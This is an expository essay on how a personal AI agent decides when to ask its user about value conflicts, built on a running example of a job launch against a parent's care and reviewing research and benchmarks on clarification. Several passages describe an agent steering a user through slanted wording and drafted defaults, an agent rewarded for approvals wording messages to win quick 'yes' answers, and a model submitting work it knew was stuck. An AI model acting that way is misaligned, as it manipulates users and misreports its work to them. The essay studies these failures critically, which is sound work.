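In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examine a compromise called bounded deferral. The user sets a maximum delay, and a message that comes in while the user is busy is held until the user is free or the limit is reached, whichever comes first.

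The researchers logged 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees, using each person's own rules about what counted as busy. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two. They also calculated the effect of deferring email alerts over a week for two employees. A wait of up to four minutes would have cut the alerts at busy times from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other.

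A pause in typing is long enough for Maya to glance at an email alert, but not to think about six weeks away from home. The agent therefore needs to wait for a longer break before asking about the launch, and to allow more time for one to come. It can set that limit by counting back from the manager's deadline. If he wants an answer by 5 p.m. on Thursday, and Maya will need an evening to talk to her father, the agent has to ask by Wednesday afternoon, even if she is in meetings all day.

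People often accept a delay that protects their concentration. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 students and professionals to judge scenarios in which an assistant offered unrequested help. In one comparison, immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and put no deadline at risk, but 64% preferred the assistant to work overnight and show them the result later. The scenarios were about help with tasks, so they don't show how long people would want an assistant to wait before asking about their own values.

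### Questions in batches

The agent can also save several questions and deliver them together. For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India to one of four notification schedules for two weeks. Everyone could still open an app to look for messages. These are their average daily ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

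| | As usual | Every hour | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Productivity | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Anxiety | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Feeling of missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

Getting notifications in three batches a day reduced stress and made people feel more productive, while hourly batches made little difference. People who got no notifications were more anxious than those who got them as usual. The evidence is not very strong, because the researchers compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and almost a third of the people who started didn't complete enough surveys to be included.

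The last row suggests that if Maya worries her personal agent is holding something back, she may keep opening the app to check. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked people to turn off email notifications, some checked their email less often, but others checked it more often.

Fitz and colleagues delayed every notification alike, but an agent doesn't have to. It can save minor questions for an evening batch, send urgent ones separately, and tell Maya it does this, so she can take a quiet afternoon as a sign that nothing urgent has come up. The question about the launch should arrive alone, because in a batch she might answer it as quickly as the questions about trains. A batch can also make a pattern easier to see. If Maya sees eight clashes with her father's call in one list, she may notice that the call no longer has a regular hour.

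### Open questions, proposals and defaults

An open question, such as "What would you like to do about the launch?", lets Maya suggest something the agent hasn't thought of, but leaves her to collect the facts. The 20 people who tried the assistant described in *ProAgent* (2025) disliked empty questions about whether they needed help, and preferred concrete information such as arrival times and price comparisons.

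A proposal such as "Shall I decline and offer Thursday at three?" takes one tap to answer, which suits the weekly meeting. It is risky for the launch because a drafted reply acts as a default, the option that goes ahead if the user does little or nothing.

Defaults can influence even serious choices. In *Default options in advance directives influence how patients set goals for end-of-life care* (2013), Halpern and colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions of an advance directive, a document that records what care a person wants if they can no longer decide. When comfort was already ticked as the goal of care, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 61% when nothing was ticked and 43% when longer life was ticked.

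The order of the options matters too, though probably less. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) studied 118 races in Ohio, where the order of names varies between precincts. Order affected the results in about half of the races, nearly always favouring the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The effect was larger in races that voters knew little about. Maya knows both sides of the launch well, so the order may matter less there than in a choice between two unfamiliar hotels. The agent can still vary the order between questions so that work doesn't always come first.

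Users reject plans more often than requests for a single permission, so they don't approve every proposal automatically. But the agent should still make proposals only for choices where a slight push would do little harm.

### What patient decision aids contain

Medicine has a well-tested format for questions like the launch, called a patient decision aid. It is often a leaflet or website, and it helps someone choose between treatments. At a minimum, it makes clear that there is a decision to make, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out which of these matter most to them.

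*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical research organisation Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 people. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised patients' knowledge by about 12 points out of 100 and made patients 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. The evidence for the second result comes from 21 of the trials and is of moderate certainty.

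Fewer patients with decision aids left the decision to their doctor, and using an aid during a consultation made it only 1.5 minutes longer. Patients with and without aids regretted their decisions about equally, so a better match with their values didn't make them happier with the outcome.

Maya would probably learn less, because she already knows her job and her father. But she may not know how many rehabilitation sessions she would miss or which flights would get her home, and the agent can find out both.

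Many aids include an exercise for the third part. According to *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool*, this helps patients identify how important each feature of a treatment is to them. In a simple exercise, the patient rates each feature. In a more elaborate one, called conjoint analysis, the patient chooses between pairs of imaginary treatments, and the tool calculates the weight of each feature from those choices.

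*Clarifying Values*, a review of trials of 43 exercises, found that the exercises reduced the share of choices that went against the person's values by four percentage points. The most effective type was multicriteria decision analysis, which typically scores each option on several criteria and weights the criteria. This is close to the weighted sum that Wang criticises, but the patient sees the result and can reject it.

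Researchers usually judge whether a choice matches someone's values by comparing it with that person's ratings. An exercise that shows people which option fits their ratings could improve this match without improving their judgment. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, report that the exercise improved the match, but patients felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted, so their judgment may not have improved.

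The agent should give Maya the facts every time, but give her an exercise only if she wants one, because being asked to trade her father's sessions against her salary could offend her.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

An agent that sets out both sides and recommends nothing can still influence its user. The most direct evidence comes from Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a preregistered experiment with 200 US adults. It had three phases:

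1. Everyone read a real dilemma that somebody had posted on Reddit, wrote advice for that person, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.
2. Everyone did the same with a second dilemma, but before writing, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.
3. Everyone did the same with a third dilemma, without any AI.

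One of the dilemmas resembles Maya's. The poster can take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner wants to live.

The conversations lasted at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any values, recommend anything or settle the dilemma. The instructions didn't name any values.

Rahman and colleagues measured how far people put personal goals ahead of social ones:

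personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

O is openness to change, E is self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), C is conservation (such as security and tradition), and T is self-transcendence (including care for others). Each is the person's average rating, from 1 to 6, for that group of values, minus their average rating for all the values. Each multiplier is the number of questions in that group. A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social goals, and a positive score means more weight on personal ones.

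All four groups began on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three groups that had talked to a model moved to the personal side. Compared with the people who read the fixed text, their scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These are small to medium effects, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from higher self-enhancement scores, and people didn't report caring much less about others.

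The shift was gone by the next questionnaire, after a task that took about six minutes. The differences from the fixed-text group then ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, which could easily be chance. People's opinions of the AI didn't predict how far they had shifted, so asking users whether an agent seems fair might not reveal this kind of influence.

The study doesn't show that anybody chose differently, because the researchers didn't score which side the advice favoured. Participants were advising strangers, and their priorities might shift more or less when their own job is at stake. Talking took about four minutes longer than reading, so some of the shift may come from the extra time spent thinking. Nobody faced the second dilemma without AI, so the fixed text may also have influenced participants.

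The result is still awkward for an agent that only means to ask. The agent chooses which considerations to mention and how long to discuss each one, and any shift in the user's priorities is largest right when the user answers. If Maya discusses the launch with her agent for ten minutes and then taps "accept", she may be acting on a priority that would have faded by that evening.

A short written message is probably safer than a conversation as a first step. If Maya wants to talk it through, the agent can help and then, if the deadline allows, suggest that she wait until morning to answer. It shouldn't store the priorities she expresses during the conversation as facts about her.

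### Keeping both options open

While Maya thinks, the agent can take holding actions. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels of help: preparing material without showing or applying it, suggesting something for review, and acting without further approval. Preparation is the safest holding action because nobody else sees it. The agent can look up flights and draft both an acceptance and a refusal.

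Other holding actions affect the outside world, so they need more care. A refundable hotel booking is fine if Maya has allowed the agent to make one and the free cancellation period ends after the manager's deadline. "Provisionally" cancelling her father's clinic appointments is not acceptable, because the clinic may give the slots to someone else. Asking a neighbour to drive him would be easy to undo, but the neighbour might tell him about the launch.

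Several steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to make one choice the default. Suppose the agent has reserved the flights and the hotel and found a driver before Maya decides. She can then accept with one tap, but to decline she has to cancel everything. While it waits for her answer, the agent should prefer steps that leave both choices about equally easy, and it should list the steps it has taken.

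The agent also needs a plan for when the hold ends. If Maya hasn't answered by noon on Thursday, it can ask the manager for another day. It shouldn't accept just to keep the job available, because withdrawing later could damage her reputation at work.

### Two messages about the launch

Here is a message that tilts the choice towards the launch:

> 1. Great news! You've been chosen to lead the client launch.
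> 2. It's a big step up in your career.
> 3. It overlaps with some of your dad's appointments, but I can book him a car.
> 4. Your manager is keen to hear back soon.
> 5. I've drafted an acceptance.
> 6. Shall I send it?

And here is a more balanced one:

> Your manager has offered you the lead on the client launch, which would take you away from home from 8 June to 17 July. In January you told me you wanted to lead a launch this year. In March you promised to take your dad to rehabilitation, and all 12 sessions are in those six weeks. If you go, you can fly home for 4 of them. If you stay, somebody else will lead this launch, and I don't know when there will be another. Your manager needs an answer by 5 p.m. on Thursday. I've thanked him and said you'll reply by then. I haven't accepted or declined, and your dad's appointments are unchanged. If I don't hear from you by noon on Thursday,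 I'll ask your manager for another day, but he may say no. Would you like to stay, go, or look at something else first?

The differences, line by line, are:

1. "Great news" assumes that Maya will want the job. The balanced version gives her the dates and makes clear that she would be away.
2. The tilted version mentions only her career. The balanced version includes both values and when she expressed them, so she can see that the January wish came before the stroke.
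3. "Some of your dad's appointments" hides the size of the loss, and the offer of a car assumes that she only promised him transport. The balanced version describes what she gives up either way, and admits what the agent doesn't know.
4. "Soon" hurries her. An exact deadline shows her how long she has.
5. The drafted acceptance makes going the default. The balanced version describes the holding action and what will happen if she doesn't reply.
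6. "Shall I send it?" is a question about an email. The balanced version asks about the decision itself and leaves room for a third option. It puts staying first because the line about consequences put going first.

The second message may lean slightly towards her father, because twelve sessions are easy to picture while the benefit to her career stays vague. It is also much longer than the first. That length is reasonable for the launch, but one line is enough for a meeting that clashes with the call.

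### From one answer to a standing rule

If Maya decides to stay, that one choice is too little evidence for the agent to record that she puts family before work. With the invented scores used earlier, going and staying would tie at a career weight of 0.5, so her decision fits any weight below 0.5.

Now suppose a two-day course would gain 2 points for her career and lose 1 for care. She should take it if her career weight is above 1/(2 + 1), or about 0.33. Weights of 0.3 and 0.4 both fit her decision about the launch, but an agent that had stored 0.3 would decline the course, and one that had stored 0.4 would accept it. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* supports the same caution, reporting that older patients' choices about specific treatments don't always reflect their underlying values.

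The agent should therefore store the launch as one decision, with its date and circumstances. The weekly call is a better candidate for a standing rule because similar cases keep coming up. After Maya has given the same answer a few times, the agent could propose:

> Until your dad's rehabilitation ends on 17 July, I'll decline routine meetings that clash with your weekly call and offer another time. I'll still ask you about meetings with clients or your manager. This rule would have covered six of the last eight clashes.

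The rule covers only cases like those she has already decided, with the same two values and similar stakes. The last sentence lets her test the rule on real examples. This is useful because people can be wrong about what they generally want from an assistant. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports this for help with writing.

Research on advance directives gives some idea of how quickly such rules go out of date. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share who changed. Changes were linked to patients' health, emotional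 state and understanding of their prognosis.

Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, found the opposite among more than 5,000 Dutch people who already had advance directives. After an event such as an illness or a death in the family, about 97 to 98% said their preferences were unchanged or stronger.

Two differences between the studies partly reconcile their results. The Dutch participants belonged to associations that provide these documents, so they had probably thought hard about their wishes. They also judged for themselves whether their preferences had changed, while Murali and colleagues counted changes between one assessment and the next. Someone can feel sure that their views are constant and still give different answers. Maya, who might approve a rule between two meetings, is probably more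 like the patients in the review.

Some priorities are also more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, the importance of being comfortable stayed stable for 86% of them, but the importance of living longer stayed stable for only 61%.

A rule should therefore lapse when the circumstances behind it change, such as when the rehabilitation ends or Maya changes jobs. It also needs an expiry date, in case the agent misses the change. When the rule lapses, the agent can mention it in the evening summary and go back to asking.

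Rules that require the agent to ask need different treatment. In one of Oh and colleagues' scenarios, a language student tells an assistant always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar, but it later adds a suitable session without asking. When an assistant in these scenarios went from following such preferences to ignoring them, people's trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, although the work was correct. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when the assistant went back to following them. If Maya has told her agent always to ask before moving the call, it should follow that rule until she withdraws it.

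## Training an agent to know when to ask

A developer usually has to train a language model to ask at the right moments, but the most common training method discourages asking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer.

Because raters judge one reply at a time, they can rate a confident answer above a useful question. In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One model guesses how to treat capitals and common words, then writes the program, while another asks the user first. An automated judge rates the first reply as more helpful because it looks more complete, although the program is wrong.

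A rater might likewise prefer "I've accepted the launch and booked your flights" to a question about Maya's father. The rater won't see Maya regret the launch, and isn't the one interrupted when the agent asks her a needless question. The ratings therefore leave out the main harms of asking too rarely or too often.

### How little models ask

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models discover what a user wants. Each problem came with an invented user who had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as a wish for plain language or reassurance. The models could ask five questions but asked about 1.5 on average. In 29% of the 210 combinations of model and task, their personalised answers suited the user less well than generic ones.

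Telling a model to ask more questions is not enough. In general, models that asked more questions did better, but making them ask a fixed number didn't help in maths and science, where more questions made the answers fit worse.

Those models are now old, but newer ones don't always ask more. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to place the piece that a partner meant. With text input, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns and the newer GPT-5.5 in 8.8%. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that models also asked fewer questions at higher reasoning settings, apparently because they spent the extra effort on improving their answers.

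### Scoring how the conversation turns out

CollabLLM's remedy is to score a reply by what happens after it. During training, a second language model plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. The program simulates the next few turns after each possible reply and averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

score = task success + engagement − min(λ × length, 1)

Another model rates engagement. Length is the amount of text the user reads and writes, and λ sets its weight. A question can now score higher than a guess because the simulated user's answer leads to a better result.

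The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had 201 people write documents with it or with one of two untrained versions. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the untrained version that had instructions to ask questions, partly because it repeated itself.

The trained model also asked more needless questions. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

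The score probably contributes to this because it rewards engagement and measures the user's burden in words. "Do you want to lead the launch?" is seven words long but could occupy Maya's whole evening. The simulation also ends after a few turns, long before she could regret anything.

### Rewarding the questions themselves

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, reward good questions directly. They took maths and medical exam questions, had a model remove facts needed for the answer, and kept a list of what was missing. A larger model then played the user and scored each turn:

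| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks about everything on the list | +1 |
| Asks about part of it | +0.8 |
| Asks about nothing on it | −0.8 |
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | +1 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on new questions with missing facts from 33% to 62%. But on a separate set of everyday tasks, the trained model asked questions about 37.5% of the clear ones, while the original model asked about none. All the reported rates for clear tasks are multiples of an eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks. The result still makes sense, because every training question had something wrong with it, so the model never practised responding to a complete request without asking a question.

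*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used longer jobs, in which an agent wrote database queries or repaired software and had three to five gaps in its instructions to discover along the way. The agent earned 0.3 for a question about a gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question, and received a bonus at the end equal to the share of gaps it had found.

The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new ones. After training, the model found more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on databases also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps.

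These rewards make questions cheap. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus 0.25 of the final bonus. If a question has probability p of finding one, asking pays when

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 0.15. The agent therefore gains by asking even if five questions in six are useless. A programmer who is waiting for the result might accept that, but Maya would soon stop reading.

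### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an agent share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent does well if it gives the person what they want, whether or not they approve at the time. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), this setup gives the agent a reason to ask questions and removes the incentive to deceive the user for a better rating.

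Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply this idea to language-model agents without any further training. Their program, REVOIR, estimates the value of a question much as Dong and colleagues' method does, but it also considers that the user might correct a wrong action. It asks when

value of acting after an answer − burden of the question and answer

is greater than

value of acting now + value of acting again after a correction − burden of the correction

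In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of them. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer to a factual question, REVOIR asked less often. Asking less often suits the weekly call but not the launch, where a correction might come too late.

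REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and no real users tested it. Like other assistance games, it also assumes that the person already knows the objective, an assumption that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states explicitly. Maya may not know whether she wants the launch. An agent that assumes she knows could treat "I don't know" as an unclear answer and keep asking when she needs time.

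Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, drop the assumption that goals stay fixed. Their coauthor Dylan Hadfield-Menell explains why in Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design*: "You can't hide from the fact that people's goals change during an interaction." Their method, GOOD, also works without training. After each exchange, it does the following:

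1. A language model proposes sets of goals that the user might have.
2. It removes sets that no longer fit the conversation.
3. It compares the remaining sets in pairs, judging which is more likely.
4. It estimates each set's win rate as α/(α + β), where α is the points won and β the points lost.
5. It acts on sets with a high win rate and little remaining doubt, or talks to the user about the others.

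GOOD is much better at ranking candidate goals than at proposing them. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, GOOD picked the right goal every time when that goal was among the candidates, while simpler prompts were right 56 to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, GOOD was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the simpler methods. If Maya's agent never proposes "be with Dad at the clinic" as a goal, ranking the other goals won't help.

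GOOD can represent both of Maya's wishes at once. But in the underlying theory, the reward is the number of current goals the agent satisfies. Accepting the launch and declining it each satisfy one goal, so they earn the same reward regardless of how much each goal matters to her.

### Testing the asking rule on eight models

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) compared models' behaviour with their version of the asking rule, which weighs the labour cost of referring a decision to a person against the error cost of acting and being wrong. If an error costs four times as much as a referral, the agent should refer any decision it is less than 75% likely to get right.

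Eight models predicted real decisions people had made, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, a lender approved a loan, a reader called a comment toxic, or a viewer preferred one film to another. Each prompt included a hint about how reliable a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to act or escalate.

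The researchers then estimated how accurate its predictions had to be before each model escalated only half the time:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. Neither size nor maker predicts the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If a company replaced the model behind Maya's agent, the agent could start asking much more or much less without anyone intending it.

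To measure confidence, the researchers removed the hint and calculated the accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. Models' average confidence ranged from 76 to 97%, and their average accuracy from 75 to 80%. They were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% confidence and 78% accuracy, but its confidence ranged from 38 points too low on some loans to 27 points too high on some comments.

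Overconfidence makes an agent ask too rarely, but confidence alone didn't predict how often a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B was the most confident model and also one of the most cautious, so a designer has to measure both confidence and how often the model escalates.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to improve these decisions, counting an error as four times as bad as a referral. The table shows how often two of the models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

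| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 65% |
| State the costs | 64% | 76% |
| Allow more reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

Training worked better still. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. With 91% accuracy and a ratio of 4, for example, 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. After training on hotels, loans and comments, the model made almost no mistakes on those tasks and none on films, which it hadn't seen in training. It also handled different cost ratios and wordings.

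But the prompt contained every number the model needed. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85%, and did the same arithmetic with it. In two of the tasks, its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48 and 68% when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a referral. Nobody will give Maya's agent the probability that she wants the launch or the harm of getting it wrong, so this training would fix only the easier half of its problem, which is deciding what to do once it has those numbers.

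The study also included moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which six models escalated 68 to 100% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju think the models recognised that such cases have no objectively correct answer. Low accuracy is a simpler explanation for several of them, which escalated nearly everything unless their accuracy was very high. On the dilemmas, it was about 70% or lower. Qwen3.5-9B better supports DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's explanation, because it escalated 68% of the dilemmas at 61% accuracy but usually acted without escalating at that accuracy on other tasks.

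### Written policies and conflicts nobody foresaw

A developer can also give the agent explicit rules about which conflicts to bring to the user, such as "Ask before accepting anything that takes the user away from home for more than a week." Maya can read and change these rules, and models are fairly good at following them.

Suppose a friend from Maya's old job asks her for a reference. She wants to help him, but she thought his work was careless. Her agent drafts her letters, but its policy covers only money, travel and family, so what it does depends on the policy's default for everything else. If the default is to ask, the agent will ask about the reference, but also about every trivial matter the developer forgot to list. If the default is to settle conflicts itself, it will write the letter without mentioning this one.

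An agent that relies on learned judgment will treat the request like the most similar cases in its training. If those were ordinary recommendation letters, it will probably write a warm one. If they included conflicts between kindness and honesty, it may ask. Learned judgment is more flexible than a list, but neither Maya nor the developer can read it to see in advance what the agent will do. The evidence that such judgment carries over to new tasks comes from fairly similar ones, such as working with databases and software.

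The two approaches can be combined. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got their best results by training a model to work through a written rule, and the test for reserved decisions could serve as the rule for value conflicts. The test doesn't mention references, but it would still identify this one as a reserved decision, because the friend would care what Maya wrote, reasonable people would disagree about it, and Maya has given no standing rule. In training, the agent would practice applying the test's questions to many different cases.

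### What makes value conflicts hard to train on

Most of these methods need a correct answer to reward. Trinh and colleagues accept only gaps that have a single, unambiguous resolution, which would exclude the launch. A grader can't mark Maya's choice to stay or go as wrong, so it can only judge whether the agent was right to ask, and perhaps whether it asked fairly.

Simulated users make the task look easier than it is. In PrefDisco, each user has a fixed weight for every relevant preference and answers whatever the model asks. Li and colleagues say that their test doesn't cover preferences that change or conflict. The real Maya might say "I don't know", ask for another day, or change her mind after talking to her father. A simulated Maya would immediately reply "family comes first", so an agent trained only with simulated users like her gets no practice at waiting.

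The user's approval is the most tempting substitute for a correct answer, because every tap on "yes" provides data with no extra work. But an agent rewarded for each "yes" may learn to word its messages for quick approval, as Mitchell and colleagues warned. It could also be rewarded for asking Maya questions with obvious answers, such as whether to keep her dentist appointment.

Assistance games avoid this in theory by rewarding what the user really wants. In practice, the developer still has to estimate that from what she says and does, so the problem comes back unless the reward is independent of which option she picks.

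### A data recipe for Maya's agent

One way to train escalation judgment is with pairs of cases that differ in a single detail, so that the model can't succeed by reacting to words like "father" or "promotion". The following pairs use conflicts from Maya's life:

| What differs | Settle and report | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The call with her father has to move for the first time | It has to move for the ninth week in a row |
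| Reversibility | She can change her pension contribution every month | Her choice is permanent |
| Standing rule | A conference clashes with a wedding, and she has said that family weddings come first | She has given no rule |
| Whether a rule still holds | She told the agent to accept any launch, and nothing has changed since | Her father has had a stroke since then |

The data also needs pairs of cases whose differences shouldn't affect whether the agent asks. Maya's agent should ask her about the launch regardless of whether her manager's email is cheerful or blunt, or mentions her career.

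Training only on pairs would teach the agent to ask far too often, because half the examples would call for a question. Most training cases should therefore be ordinary errands that need no question. Zhao and colleagues' training lacked such cases.

The reward should penalize the agent separately for settling a conflict that belongs with the user and for asking a needless question. Suppose that 10 of 200 conflicts belong with the user, and that the agent loses 20 points for each of those it settles itself and 1 point for each needless question.

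| Agent | Conflicts it should have surfaced | Needless questions | Correct decisions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 10 | 0 | 95% | 200 |
| Always asks | 0 | 190 | 5% | 190 |
| Asks selectively | 1 | 19 | 90% | 39 |

Training on the share of correct decisions would favour the agent that never asks. With separate penalties for missed and needless questions, the selective agent does best by far. If q is the probability that a conflict should go back to the user, asking lowers the agent's expected penalty when 20q > 1 − q, or when q is above about 5%. The penalty for a missed question should rise with the stakes, and the penalty for a needless one should rise with the number of questions Maya has already been asked that week.

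If the agent was right to ask, it should earn the same reward whether Maya says "stay", "go" or "I don't know", so that it gains nothing by steering her towards an answer. A separate grader can take off points for slanted wording, such as a message that describes only one side.

Nobody has tested this recipe, and the labels would be the hardest part to get right. Outside labellers can judge whether a choice is permanent, but they can't reliably judge which choices a particular user would want to make herself. The developer could ask volunteers to review a sample of their own agents' decisions, including those the agents made without asking, and say which ones they would have wanted to make themselves. The volunteers should answer before they know how each decision turned out, because someone whose agent happened to guess well may forget that she would have wanted to be asked.

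## Testing whether an agent asks about the right things

Counting an agent's questions is a poor way to test its judgment. Suppose three versions of Maya's agent each ask her one question this week. The first asks whether she wants to lead the launch or stay with her father. The second asks which train to book, and accepts the launch role without telling her. The third asks which days her father goes to the clinic, works out that she could fly home for some of them, and accepts the role. A count would score all three the same, even though only the first asked her about the conflict.

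A test therefore has to distinguish between asking too much, asking too little and asking about the wrong thing. The last error is the easiest to miss, because the record contains a question to Maya about the launch, and she may feel consulted.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues, who trained a model to find gaps in its instructions, score questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

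precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score stays low if either the share of gaps resolved or the precision is low. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, giving it a precision of 8%, scores 14.5%.

Suppose a test of a personal agent contains 20 conflicts that the agent should bring to the user. Each conflict it misses wastes 900 minutes of the user's time, the figure used earlier for the launch, and each needless question wastes 5.

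| | Agent that asks often | Agent that asks rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 30 | 8 |
| Relevant questions, each about a different conflict | 15 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Ask-F1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Missed conflicts | 5 | 12 |
| Needless questions | 15 | 0 |
| Loss in minutes | 4,575 | 10,800 |

The scores are nearly equal, but the agent that seldom asks does its user more than twice as much harm. Ask-F1 doesn't reflect this because it gives precision and recall the same weight. A tester could give recall more weight, but no single weight suits both the launch and a choice of train. It is better to count needless questions and missed questions separately and multiply each count by the harm that kind of error does.

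Ask-F1 also can't distinguish a question about the wrong thing from any other irrelevant question. If the agent asks only about clinic days, the score falls because the question is irrelevant and leaves the conflict unresolved, but it would fall just as much if the agent had asked only about Maya's favourite colour.

### How often models find the gaps

HiL-Bench, the test that Ask-F1 comes from, has 300 tasks, half about repairing software and half about querying databases. Annotators put 1,131 gaps into the tasks. About 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictory instructions. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question is about one of the gaps, the colleague gives the missing information. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

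Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking and could usually pass with all the information. A failure is therefore more likely to come from poor asking than from poor programming. These are the results for databases, where a model passes if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Model | Passed with all the information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
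|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

On software tasks, no model resolved more than 36.2% of the gaps, Ask-F1 ranged from 29.9% to 41.1%, and pass rates fell to between 1.3% and 9.4%.

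An agent finds most gaps only after it starts work. When Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions from the database instructions without looking at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Maya's launch is similar, since the manager's email doesn't mention her father. Even when Opus 4.6 noticed a gap, it didn't always ask about it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

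A later test on personal tasks, mostly with newer models, found the same weakness. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 5, a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and 3,051 past events from one invented user's life. A typical request was "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent could find the restaurant in the user's history, but it had to ask for the time and the number of people.

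The best model asked for 44% of the details that only the user could provide. Between 60% and 77% of what the models asked for was necessary. This measure, precision, is stricter here than in Trinh and colleagues' formula because a repeated request counts against the agent. That suits a personal agent, whose user is likely to ignore repeats.

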